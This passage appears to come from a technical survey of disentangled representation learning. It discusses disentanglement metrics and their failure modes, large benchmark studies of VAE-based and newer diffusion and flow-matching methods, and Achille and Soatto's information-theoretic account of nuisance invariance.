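
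Whether a metric should penalize a representation for copying a factor across several coordinates depends on what the representation is for. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for sequential data such as video, drops the requirement of one coordinate per factor because a factor such as age or hair colour may need several. It uses labels to find the group of coordinates that encodes each factor.

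### How far the scores agree

Locatello and colleagues computed six of these scores (all but MCC) for more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. All except modularity were correlated with one another. The correlations were strong on dSprites and two of its variants, but only mild on the other datasets. The most strongly correlated pairs were BetaVAE with FactorVAE, and MIG with DCI disentanglement.

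The agreement between MIG and DCI disentanglement is surprising, given how differently they treat a copied factor. In the longer 2020 version of the study, Locatello and colleagues applied every score's summary formula to the same table. MIG then agreed closely with SAP and DCI completeness, but less with DCI disentanglement. So part of the agreement in the first comparison came from how the tables were estimated. The trained models also rarely spread one factor over several coordinates, the case where MIG and DCI disentanglement differ most.

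Disentanglement metrics can rank the same models in opposite orders. Two models trained on 3D Shapes had latent traversals that looked about equally well separated. The first scored higher on MIG (0.66 versus 0.33), but the second scored higher on DCI disentanglement (0.94 versus 0.77).

Changing how the table is estimated could also change the ranking of models. For one model, object colour and size appeared to be the most entangled factors when the table was built from tree importances, but viewing angle and wall colour did when it was built from mutual information. Recomputing the scores with 10,000 fresh examples gave nearly the same rankings, but rankings from 100 examples were much less reliable. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI formula, ideally with both kinds of table.

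### Codes with known faults

Agreement between scores doesn't show that they are right, because they may share a fault. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) therefore tested scores on codes they constructed instead of trained. They sampled the true factors and applied a known transformation to them, so any error came from the score. They focused on MCC, DCI disentanglement and R², and found conditions under which each gives misleading results.

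**Correlated factors.** Suppose two factors have correlation ρ, and each coordinate is one factor plus ε times the other. The correlation between each coordinate and its main factor is

(1 + ερ)/√(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

A code that mixes two factors as a + εb, with ε = 0.5, has a correlation with a of 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when their correlation ρ is 0.9. The correlation rises because most mixtures of two highly correlated factors also correlate highly with each factor. In the experiments, entangled codes reached a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.97. But the effect depends on the mixture. In the 45-degree mixture, the difference a − b cancels what the factors share, and the MCC falls from 0.71 for independent factors to 0.60 at ρ = 0.9.

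DCI disentanglement dropped to nearly zero even for moderately mixed codes. Joshi and colleagues count this as a false negative because a linear map can still recover all the factors. That is fair when testing a theorem that guarantees recovery only up to a linear map, but a low score is correct if the question is whether each coordinate encodes its own factor.

**Missing factors.** Joshi and colleagues also tested representations that kept only some of ten independent factors, each perfectly encoded in its own coordinate. Their version of MCC averages only over matched pairs, so it stayed at 1 even with a single factor left. They report that DCI disentanglement was also perfect with nine of the ten factors lost, and prove that it tends to 1 with unlimited data. A lost factor gets no importance in the table, so it has no weight in the average. R² was close to the fraction of factors kept,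 about 0.1 with one left.

The paper is inconsistent about DCI, since it elsewhere describes a score that falls steadily as factors disappear. The choice of probe may explain the inconsistency. The proof assumes that a lost factor gets no importance, but common software for boosted trees scales each factor's importances to sum to 1, even when the trees have only fitted noise. A single remaining coordinate would then seem important for all ten factors, and its score would be 0.

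Disentanglement measures can fail when a code has more coordinates than factors. A code that stores each factor as a sine and a cosine keeps all the information, but no single coordinate matches the factor. MCC was about 0.85 for such codes and fell to about 0.65 when each factor was spread over ten coordinates. DCI disentanglement handled these codes correctly but failed on linear mixtures, where its score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many coordinates as factors to 0.80 with ten times as many. This is probably because some coordinates in a large random mixture happen to lie close to a factor, and the probe relies on those.

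MCC can be high even when a representation is pure noise. With few samples, some coordinates correlate with a factor by chance, and MCC uses the best matches. For m random coordinates and n samples, the expected MCC is at least roughly √(2 log m / n). Joshi and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.83 for noise with half as many coordinates as samples, and they call MCC unreliable whenever m/n exceeds about 0.1.

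This rule is too strict for large samples, because their formula depends on log m / n rather than m/n. The values they list for the formula correspond to ten coordinates, so an m/n of 0.5 means only 20 samples. The formula gives about 0.20 for 4,096 coordinates and 400 samples, although m/n is above 10, and 0.13 for 64 coordinates and 500 samples. They also recommend scoring a random code of the same size on the same number of samples and reporting the result as a baseline, which avoids the problem. R² on held-out data stayed near zero for noise.

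All of these codes are artificial, and Joshi and colleagues did not test discrete factors or encoders that add noise. Shape in dSprites is discrete and VAE encoders add noise, so the experiments show how the measures can fail but not how often they fail in trained VAEs.

### Which factors are the true ones?

Every score so far takes the list of factors for granted. Joshi and colleagues question this with the example of a current flowing through a resistor, where instruments record the ambient temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. One can measure all four separately but can't vary them separately, because

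R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR.

Here R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α describes how strongly resistance depends on temperature. The four listed quantities have only two degrees of freedom. A code with coordinates for T and I contains all the information in the list, but a code with all four quantities is also correct. A network that has never been given Ohm's law has no reason to leave voltage out. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation.

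The scores handle such redundancy badly. When one factor was the cube of another and the code omitted it, R² and DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1. When the omitted factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, no score showed that it was redundant. R² fell as if the code had lost information, and MCC stayed at 1, as it does whatever is missing. This is partly a weakness of the probes, since a sufficiently flexible one could in principle learn V = IR.

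Even with a better probe, the score would still depend on which list of factors we choose. A code with one coordinate for temperature and one for voltage is perfectly disentangled when compared with the list (temperature, voltage), but when compared with (temperature, current), its second coordinate mixes both factors. Similarly, the network of Muñoz-Gil and colleagues learned charge divided by mass, so it would score lower against a list of mass and charge. In dSprites, the people who wrote the generating program chose the list, so a high score means that the code matches their description of the images.

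### What published scores show

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning, which looks for factors with causal meaning. MCC was the most common score, used in 25 papers, followed by R² in nine and DCI in two. Many claims of successful recovery therefore rely on MCC, which correlated factors can inflate.

The claims may still be correct. The iVAE's high correlations, for example, came from five coordinates and 40,000 data points, too many for chance to explain them. But a moderate MCC can be weak evidence of disentanglement, since even the 45-degree mixture in the toy case scored 0.71. Simon and colleagues therefore had good reason to supplement MCC with a nonlinear version of the Amari distance, which is zero only if the code matches the true factors up to reordering and a separate transformation of each factor. This distance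 requires the derivatives of the true decoder, so it is mainly useful for artificial data.

Papers can catch more failures by reporting scores with different weaknesses. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025), for example, reports that its method, Cliff, outperforms others on both MCC and DCI. When factors are correlated, a code that mixes them can get a high MCC, but it should still get a low DCI disentanglement score. A missing factor may not show up in either score, so a paper should also report R² or DCI's informativeness. R² is not enough on its own, because it was a perfect 1 for the mixture in the toy case.

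### Scores without labels

Without a list of true factors, researchers usually inspect latent traversals, which Kim and Mnih consider too subjective and slow for comparing methods. Lang and colleagues propose a latent space separation index that needs no labels. Its main version varies one latent coordinate at a time and measures how much each feature (a pixel or a table column) changes in the decoder's output. It then compares these changes for every pair of coordinates. The index is 1 if the coordinates affect entirely different features, and it falls as their effects overlap. Two further terms lower it if the code leaves many features unexplained or relies on only a few coordinates.

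Lang and colleagues checked the index against the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores on two synthetic tables with known factors. They describe the relationship as consistently monotonic, but their results don't quite support this. On the smaller table, the β-VAE had the lowest index of six models (0.37) but the third-highest FactorVAE score (0.89).

Images pose a bigger problem because factors often change the same pixels. In dSprites, for example, horizontal and vertical position affect nearly the same pixels over the whole dataset, so even a perfect code would have heavily overlapping profiles. The best model's index was 0.116 on CelebA and 0.184 on MNIST, and we can't tell from such low values whether the coordinates mix factors.

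The index can even give a higher score to the wrong code than to the true factors. Suppose two independent standard normal factors, a and b, produce the observations x₁ = a + b and x₂ = a − b. A code that copies x₁ and x₂ has an index of 1 because each coordinate affects only one feature, while the true factors have an index of 0 because each affects both features equally. The observations are also independent and Gaussian, so, as the impossibility theorem implies, no score computed from them alone could be used to determine which pair generated the other. Lang and colleagues call their index a non-causal proxy. It can show whether coordinates affect different parts of the input, which is useful for a table whose columns fall into natural groups, but it can't establish that those coordinates are the factors that generated the data.

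## What large tests of disentangling models found

New disentangling methods usually outperform older ones in the papers that introduce them. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues tested whether such advantages hold when every method runs under the same conditions. They compared the β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE. They trained each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength, on each of seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models.

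The researchers fixed the network architecture, optimiser and number of latent coordinates (ten) in advance and kept them the same for all the models. Four of the seven datasets were dSprites, 3D Shapes, Cars3D (rendered cars) and SmallNORB (grey images of toys). The other three were versions of dSprites with coloured sprites, noisy backgrounds, or patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the sprite.

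### Method, setting and seed

No method was consistently best, and the methods' scores overlapped heavily. When Locatello and colleagues predicted a model's score from its method alone, they explained 37% of the variance on average. Adding the penalty strength as a predictor raised this to 59%. The other 41% came from the random seed, which therefore mattered about as much as the choice of method. A model with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting if it had a better seed. A different range of settings might have favoured some methods more, but it would not have removed the effect of the seed.

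Someone with unlabelled data can't compute any of the disentanglement scores, so Locatello and colleagues looked for substitutes that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term and the estimated total correlation. None of them reliably identified the models that separated the factors well.

They also tried choosing a setting on data with labels and reusing it elsewhere. In each trial, they took the setting that scored best for one seed, used it to train a model with another seed, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well.

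| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Ties count as successes, so chance alone would give at least 50%, and little of the advantage is left when both the dataset and the score change. Good settings did carry over between dSprites and its coloured version, but a user with a good setting still can't tell which seeds worked. The longer 2020 version of the study, with more than 14,000 models on eight datasets, reached the same conclusions.

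### Independent samples with correlated means

When Locatello and colleagues strengthened the penalties, the total correlation of the sampled codes generally fell, as intended. But researchers usually use the encoder's means as the representation, and the total correlation of the means generally rose. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the covariance of the means directly.

The encoder's noise can explain this difference. Suppose the means of two coordinates each have variance 0.1 across the dataset and covariance 0.08, so their correlation is 0.8. The encoder then adds independent noise with variance 0.9 to each. The covariance stays at 0.08, but each variance rises to 1, so the correlation between the sampled coordinates is only 0.08. For Gaussian variables the total correlation is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which gives 0.51 nats for the means and 0.003 for the samples. A penalty on the total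 correlation of the samples would therefore have almost no effect on the dependence between the means.

A stronger KL penalty makes codes noisier, which widens the gap. But each coordinate in this example carries only about 0.05 nats of information, so a high total correlation among the means may come partly from coordinates the model hardly uses. It doesn't prove that the informative coordinates mix factors.

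### Correlated factors

The factors in these datasets are independent, which is rarely true of real data. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of foot length and body height. Tall people tend to have longer feet, but we can easily imagine height or foot length changing without the other.

A VAE with one coordinate for height and another for foot length would generate too many tall people with small feet, because its prior treats the coordinates as independent. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, a model with an independent prior can match the distribution of correlated data only if its code mixes the factors. This is a worse problem than the one in the impossibility theorem, where the true code is among the many that fit perfectly. For two Gaussian factors with a correlation of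 0.9, keeping them separate lowers the log-likelihood by 0.83 nats per example, which is their total correlation.

Träuble and colleagues tested the practical effect of correlated factors by training 2,880 models with the same six methods on datasets that each had one correlated pair. A parameter σ set the strength of the correlation. At σ = 0.2, one factor typically differed from the value implied by the other by no more than about 20% of its range. The table shows how strongly the codes mixed the correlated pair.

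| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and viewing angle (3D Shapes) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Two movements of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

On 3D Shapes, even the best of 180 models by DCI score mixed size with viewing angle. One coordinate followed the line along which size and angle increased together, and another moved across that line. The effect was much smaller on dSprites and MPI3D, where the codes already mixed other pairs of factors more.

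A few labels can undo much of the mixing. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to find the two mixed coordinates and fit a linear regression from them to the true factors. This lowered the mixing score on 3D Shapes from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels lowered it only slightly further, to 0.15. The regression can fail if more than two coordinates are mixed, or if a factor such as colour has no natural order. Training on pairs of images that differ in one factor also worked well, often giving a perfect DCI score, even though the pairs preserved the correlation.

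*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) replaced independence with the weaker requirement that every combination of coordinate values be possible. For each pair of coordinates, the method forms all combinations of the values in a batch, measures the distance from each combination to the nearest code, and penalises the largest distance. If a batch contains only the codes (0, 0) and (1, 1), the combination (0, 1) is at distance 1 from both. Adding one code at (0, 1) and one at (1, 0) reduces the penalty to zero, even if thousands of other codes are at (0, 0) and (1, 1).

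They trained on correlated versions of 3D Shapes, with σ = 0.1 for the pairs, and tested on uncorrelated data. These are the median DCI disentanglement scores:

| Correlation in training | β-VAE | β-VAE with the support penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| One pair | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Two pairs | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Three pairs | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| One factor with all the others | 0.38 | 0.64 |

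The support penalty helped throughout, but it did not remove the effect of correlation. With one correlated pair of factors on dSprites, it raised the score only from 0.10 to 0.20. On MPI3D, the combined method worked best with β = 0, which removes the KL penalty. Limiting information as the β-VAE does therefore did not help there once the support penalty was in place.

A newer method appears to cope better with correlated factors. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) describes a model that learns by mixing parts of the codes of different images according to fixed rules, with an objective that favours valid combinations. When three pairs of factors in 3D Shapes were correlated in the same way, the model's DCI score fell only from 0.84 to 0.80, while the β-VAE's score roughly halved. The newer model's scores are averages over three seeds, with standard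 deviations of up to 0.1, so its small fall could be due to chance.

Labels alone do not solve the problem if the objective still requires the codes to be independent, because accurate codes for correlated attributes must share information. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) therefore describes a method that minimises only the mutual information that remains between codes once the correlated attributes are known. Codes for height and foot length can then be correlated across a population, as long as they are independent among people of the same height and foot length.

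### Learning from fewer examples

A common argument for disentangling is that a later task should need fewer labelled examples if each factor has its own coordinate. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the true factors from the codes. They divided the accuracy with 100 labels by the accuracy with 10,000, and found that more disentangled codes did not reliably have a higher ratio. Higher disentanglement scores were associated with better accuracy on the dSprites datasets and to some degree on 3D Shapes, but possibly because some of the scores also measure how much information a code contains. They also warned that few of their models were well disentangled, so better disentangled codes might give a different result.

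Results were more positive on a harder task. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) built puzzles from dSprites and 3D Shapes in the style of an IQ test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing, and one to three factors stay constant along each row. The first row might contain three hearts and the second three squares, so if the third begins with two ellipses, the answer must also be an ellipse. The network chooses among six answers, and each of the five wrong ones changes at least one factor that should stay constant.

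Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 encoders, then trained 3,600 reasoning networks on the encoders' codes. Networks with more disentangled codes learned faster and from fewer puzzles. This is probably because the puzzles require comparing one factor across several images, which is easier when the factor has its own coordinate than when the network must first learn to separate it from the others.

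Locatello and colleagues later repeated the test on 3D Shapes, with encoders trained on pairs of images, and also found that disentangling helped only when the reasoning network had seen few examples. So disentangling can speed up learning without improving the final result.

### Unseen combinations and values

If a model has separate coordinates for shape and position, it should in principle draw a familiar shape in a place where that shape never appeared during training. Montero and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* by leaving combinations of factor values out of the training data. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) recounts that highly disentangled VAEs succeeded when a single combination of all the factors was missing, but failed when every combination with particular values of some factors was missing. In dSprites, the easy case might be leaving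 out a heart of one size, angle and position, and the hard case might be leaving out every heart on the right.

Montero and colleagues got the same outcome when they gave the decoder perfectly disentangled codes, so poor separation can't be the only cause. The decoder still has to learn to draw a heart on the right, and the data contain no example of one.

Some models do better. Träuble and colleagues found that their best model on correlated 3D Shapes could reconstruct large objects at small viewing angles, a combination with essentially zero probability in training, even though its code mixed size and viewing angle. So separating the factors was not necessary for this reconstruction, nor was it sufficient for Montero's harder tests.

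The result may depend on whether the factors interact, that is, whether the effect of one depends on the value of another. For example, rotation changes the pixels of a heart and a square differently. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Montero and colleagues in which highly disentangled models still failed on new combinations of interacting factors. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) calls the link between disentanglement and generalisation an open question. It notes that Montero's tests covered only unsupervised models and models that represent a scene as separate objects.

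Extrapolation is harder still, because the test images contain factor values outside the training range, such as larger objects than any in training. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) tested how well networks could infer factors from such images, using 17 learning approaches, with and without labels. All 17 struggled, especially on more realistic images. When only one factor was outside its training range, though, the models could still infer the others fairly well.

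*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2021) reported a more encouraging result, using a million simulated images of a robotic arm and over 1,800 real photographs of the same setup. More disentangled codes supported better predictions in new situations if the encoder had been trained on similar images. Disentanglement helped much less when the images were unlike the encoder's training images. This fits Montero's results, since separate coordinates are only useful if the networks that produce and use them still work.

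### Single neurons in the macaque

Some evidence for the β-VAE comes from neuroscience. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) compared the model's coordinates with recordings from 159 neurons in a face area of the macaque brain, taken while the monkeys looked at 2,100 faces. Single coordinates, for properties such as age or gender, matched the responses of single neurons better than units in several other models did, including face classifiers and a hand-built model of face shape and appearance. Higgins and colleagues could also reconstruct unfamiliar faces from the activity of a handful of neurons by converting that activity into values for the matched coordinates and feeding them to the decoder.

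A rotated code contains the same information as the original, so a comparison of whole populations might not distinguish the two. Matching single units does distinguish them, so this result is evidence that the β-VAE's axes are not arbitrary. But 159 neurons are a tiny sample from one brain area, and faces are an unusual category with brain regions of their own. The match also doesn't show that the brain learns by limiting information, since other learning rules could lead to the same axes. A person still had to look at the decoded faces and decide that a coordinate meant "age".

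### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons of VAEs, like the 2019 study, found that no method wins everywhere. In the 90 runs by Roy and colleagues, the β-VAE had the best DCI score on dSprites (0.31) and DIP-VAE-II had the best on 3D Shapes (0.87). On the CelebA faces, no model scored above 0.10, and the plain VAE was first. Seeds still mattered, as the β-VAE's score on dSprites had a standard deviation of 0.13 over three runs. The β-TCVAE in these runs gave every part of the KL term a weight of 1, making it in effect another plain VAE, so its results don't show the effect of penalising total correlation.

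Even the order of two methods can reverse between papers. A VQ-VAE replaces the continuous code with entries from a learned list of vectors, called a codebook. In Roy and colleagues' experiments on 3D Shapes, the VQ-VAE scored 0.42 on DCI disentanglement and the β-VAE scored 0.81. In *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026) report 0.71 for the VQ-VAE and 0.45 for the β-VAE on the same dataset. They tuned one setting for each model and dataset, while Roy and colleagues used fixed settings. The implementations also differed.

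Velasquez Olivera and colleagues also propose their own method. Its code is a sum of pairs, each combining a fixed random vector that identifies a slot with a codebook entry that gives the slot's value. An approximate inverse operation retrieves each slot's value. Averaged over four datasets, the method scored 0.67 on DCI disentanglement, compared with 0.62 for the VQ-VAE and 0.31 for the β-VAE.

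They prove that the noise in the retrieved values is nearly independent across slots when the vectors are long, and that the code has a limited capacity. They argue that this discourages storing a factor twice. But independent mixtures of the factors would also avoid repetition, so the argument doesn't explain why the slots should match the factors.

The largest gains have come from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and from flow matching, which learns a velocity that carries random noise to an image. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one network to summarise an image as 20 vectors, called tokens, and a second to predict the velocity. The second network can look up individual tokens at each place in the image. The method divides the velocity among the tokens and penalises overlap between their shares.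 The table gives DCI disentanglement scores from the paper's comparison.

| Method | Type | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | MPI3D (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | VAE | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| DAVA | VAE | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| DisCo-GAN | GAN | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| EncDiff | Diffusion | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| DyGA | Diffusion | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Chi and colleagues | Flow matching | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

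In the tests by Chi and colleagues, architecture seems to matter more than the overlap penalty. Removing the penalty lowered the MPI3D score from 0.71 to 0.64, but the score fell to 0.44 when the velocity network received the tokens through a normalisation layer and could no longer look them up individually. Increasing the number of tokens from 10 to 30 raised the score from 0.65 to 0.76, although information about each factor became more spread out. The objective has no penalty on information or total correlation, so good separation on these datasets does not require a β-VAE's tight limit on information. However, the comparison is less controlled than the 2019 study because the methods use different networks and some, including the new one, start from a pretrained image encoder.

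Chi and colleagues also repeated the test that compares accuracy with 100 labels to accuracy with 10,000. On 3D Shapes, their method kept 89% of its accuracy with the smaller set, compared with 73% for DisDiff, an older and less disentangled diffusion method. But EncDiff kept less of its accuracy than DyGA on both 3D Shapes (77% against 86%) and MPI3D (70% against 76%), despite having a higher DCI score on each. The benefit of disentanglement is easier to see than it was in 2019, but the DCI score still doesn't reliably predict it.

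Results are weaker outside simple rendered images. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* compares six methods on video, audio and time series, averaging several measures into a score between 0 and 1. The paper's own method, SSM-SKD, came first or tied for first on all six datasets, but its score fell from 0.96 on 3D Shapes videos to 0.55 on melodies and 0.42 on air-quality records. A plain VAE also scored 0.42 on air quality, and it beat the β-VAE on 3D Shapes by 0.93 to 0.82. On real videos of people talking, SSM-SKD produced blurry faces, and swapping the part of the code that represents a person's sex also changed the background.

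Many of these methods count as unsupervised because their training objective uses no factor labels, but labels or similar knowledge often enter in other ways:

| Approach | Knowledge used in training | Use of labels outside training, apart from scoring |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE and its variants | None | Often needed to choose a setting and a good run |
| Training on image pairs | Which images differ in only a few factors | None required |
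| Träuble and colleagues' correction | None | 100 labels to separate mixed coordinates |
| Conditional independence | Labels for the correlated attributes | None required |
| Velasquez Olivera and colleagues | None | Choosing the best setting for each dataset |
| Chi and colleagues | A pretrained image encoder | None required |
| SSM-SKD | The order of frames in a sequence | Matching parts of the code to factors |

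For video, a vision-language model can supply some of the missing labels, which makes it possible to score disentangling models on unlabelled data. The factors tested are then the ones that the vision-language model identifies and names. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* compared its vision-language model's labels with those of human annotators on 100 samples of the talking faces. The labels agreed on every person's sex and on 92% of backgrounds, but on only 63% of shirt colours.

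## Achille and Soatto on why a minimal representation ignores nuisances

A classifier, unlike a β-VAE, can discard whatever it does not need to predict the label. Achille and Soatto proved that if the input determines the label, a representation that keeps all the information about the label and as little as possible about the input is invariant to every nuisance. Nobody has to list or label the nuisances. But a nuisance here is any variable that is statistically independent of the label, so nuisances need not be the variables a person would call irrelevant.

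### Splitting an input into label and nuisance

Achille and Soatto reject the more obvious definition of irrelevance, I(y;n|x) = 0, as too weak. Under this definition, n is irrelevant if it adds no information about the label once we have seen the input. If the input determines the label, nothing can add information about it, so every variable would count as a nuisance, including the label itself.

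Achille and Soatto define a nuisance as any variable n that is independent of the label y, so that I(y;n) = 0. Their Proposition 2.1 shows that if the label is discrete, the input can be written as x = f(y,n), a deterministic function of the label and some nuisance. In dSprites, for example, the label could be shape, and there are 245,760 images of each shape. Suppose we list the squares, the ellipses and the hearts separately, in any order, and let n be an image's place in its list. Every place is equally likely whatever the shape, so n is independent of the label, and shape and place together identify exactly one image.

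The general proof uses the percentile construction from nonlinear ICA in reverse. It orders all possible inputs along a line, draws n uniformly between 0 and 1, and defines f(y,n) as the input at that percentile among inputs with label y.

### The bound and its proof

Suppose that z is sufficient and that a nuisance n affects z only through the input x. Proposition 3.1 then says

I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y).

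The right-hand side is the information z keeps about the input beyond the amount the label requires. The proof takes four steps:

1. The network computes z from x alone, so z carries no more information about y and n together than it does about x. That is, I(z;y,n) ≤ I(z;x), by the data processing inequality.
2. The chain rule for mutual information splits the left side into I(z;n) + I(z;y|n).
3. Because y and n are independent, learning n leaves the uncertainty about y at H(y), so I(z;y|n) = H(y) − H(y|z,n). Learning n on top of z can't increase the uncertainty about y, so this is at least H(y) − H(y|z), which is I(z;y).
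4. Because z is sufficient, I(z;y) = I(x;y). Substituting gives I(z;n) + I(x;y) ≤ I(z;x).

For the nuisance from Proposition 2.1, step 1 is an equality, because y and n together determine x. This gives

I(z;n) = I(z;x) − I(x;y) − ε,

where the residual ε = I(z;y|n) − I(x;y) lies between 0 and H(y|x). If the input determines the label, H(y|x) is zero and this nuisance reaches the bound exactly. A sufficient representation is then minimal if and only if it is invariant to all nuisances.

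For example, suppose each input is a square or a heart in one of four colours (red, orange, blue or green), with all eight combinations equally likely. Shape is the label, which takes 1 bit to specify, and colour is a nuisance, which takes 2. All quantities in the table are in bits.

| Representation | I(z;x) | I(z;x) − I(x;y) | Information about colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 3 | 2 | 2 |
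| Shape, and whether the colour is warm or cool | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shape only | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three representations allow perfect classification, so we can't tell from accuracy which one a network has learned. Sevetlidis (2026) makes this point more generally in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*. If we append any unused quantity to a representation and have the final layer ignore it, every prediction stays the same, but the representation may no longer be minimal or invariant. Evidence of invariance therefore has to come from the representation itself, or from something in the training that rules out unused quantities.

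*When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) uses the theorem to test neural codes that are supposed to represent probabilities. It checks whether the code is minimal instead of checking known nuisances one at a time, since a minimal sufficient code must be invariant to all of them.

The bound can be loose when the input does not determine the label. Suppose the label is one random bit and a sensor reads it wrongly 10% of the time. The reading is the whole input, and a sufficient representation has to keep it, which takes 1 bit. Since I(x;y) is 0.53 bits, the bound allows the representation to contain 0.47 bits about the sensor's error. It actually contains none, because the reading alone gives no information about whether it is wrong, so ε is as large as it can be.

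Uncertain labels can also make full invariance impossible. Blur may be independent of what a photograph shows, but a classifier should be less confident about a blurry photograph, so a sufficient representation has to keep some information about blur. For such cases, Achille and Soatto call a sufficient representation *maximally insensitive* to a nuisance if no other sufficient representation carries less information about that nuisance.

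### Bottlenecks and layers

The most direct way to get a minimal representation is to train with the information bottleneck loss, H(y|z) + βI(z;x). Achille and Soatto show that minimizing this loss gives a sufficient, invariant representation in the limit as β goes to zero.

If the input determines the label, β need not be small. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, prove that a copy of the label minimises this loss for every β from 0 to 1. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) restates the result for β strictly between 0 and 1, where every solution carries as much information about the input as the label does. So for a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, the ideal representation of a photograph is a single bit. It is invariant to the lighting, but also to everything about the animal except its species.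 Kolchinsky and colleagues conclude that optimality in this sense doesn't make a representation interesting or useful. They also prove that their results hold approximately when the label is nearly a function of the input.

The architecture can also limit information. Suppose a network computes a layer z₁ from the input and then z₂ from z₁. If z₂ is still sufficient, then

I(z₂;n) ≤ I(z₁;z₂) − I(x;y).

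In the colour example, if noise between the layers lets at most 1.5 bits through and the second layer still determines the shape, at most half a bit is left for colour. Achille and Soatto say such a bottleneck can come from a layer with fewer dimensions, for example after pooling, or from noise such as dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Fewer dimensions alone are not enough, because a single real number can in principle store any amount of information.

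Stacking layers helps for a similar reason. If each layer depends only on the one before it, information about a nuisance can only decrease or stay the same from one layer to the next. Achille and Soatto conclude that the last layer is more insensitive to nuisances than all the earlier ones, though strictly it is at least as insensitive, because an invertible layer discards nothing. This insensitivity is useful only if the last layer is sufficient, since a layer that outputs a constant is also perfectly invariant. Sufficiency gets harder to achieve as networks get deeper. Skip connections, which pass a layer's output around the next few layers, remove the dependence on only the previous layer, but the argument still applies to whole blocks in residual networks.

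### Squares on handwritten digits

To test the theory, Achille and Soatto added ten 4-by-4-pixel squares at random places to each MNIST digit. The digit was the label and the pattern of squares was the nuisance. They trained classifiers with different limits on the information in the weights, which also limits the information in the representation, and used the last convolutional layer before the classification step as the representation z.

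They then had to estimate I(z;n), where n is a whole image of squares and z has 7 × 7 × 192 = 9,408 numbers. They trained a discriminator, much as FactorVAE does for total correlation. It takes a pattern of squares and a representation, and outputs the probability D that the representation was drawn independently of that pattern. The average of log [(1 − D)/D] over pairs that belong together estimates the mutual information. If the representation contains no information about the squares, the best discriminator always outputs ½, and the estimate is zero.

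As the theory predicts, the estimated information about the squares fell as the limit on the weights tightened, while the information about the digit stayed constant. However, Achille and Soatto note that their estimator comes with no guarantee. A discriminator that fails to find the squares in 9,408 numbers also outputs ½, even if the information is there.

They also looked at faces, where they had no way to generate the nuisances. They trained a classifier on the 40 yes-or-no attributes in CelebA, and then a generator to produce images from the classifier's representation. With a tighter limit, the generated faces kept the hair colour, sex and expression of the original, but the background and hair style were new each time. This evidence is only visual, but it suggests that the discarded information included factors we have names for.

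Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning*, ran a more direct test, using a form of noise for which they could compute I(z;x) exactly. On digits rotated to one of five angles, a network trained with only the information bottleneck objective classified 98.0% of digits correctly. A second network could not predict the angle from the representation better than chance (20%). When the representation came from one of three older methods that did use the angles in training, the second network's accuracy was 38% or 39%. This is a good result for a method trained without the angles, although the second network's failure doesn't prove that the representation contains no information about them.

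### Nuisances without names

The experimenters chose squares and rotations as nuisances and varied them independently of the label. The nuisance in the theorem doesn't have to be a recognizable factor like these. Suppose we list the dSprites images of each shape in order of size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. An image's place in its list then combines these four factors into one number. If we shuffle the lists, the place no longer has an interpretable meaning, but it is still independent of shape and still reaches the bound.

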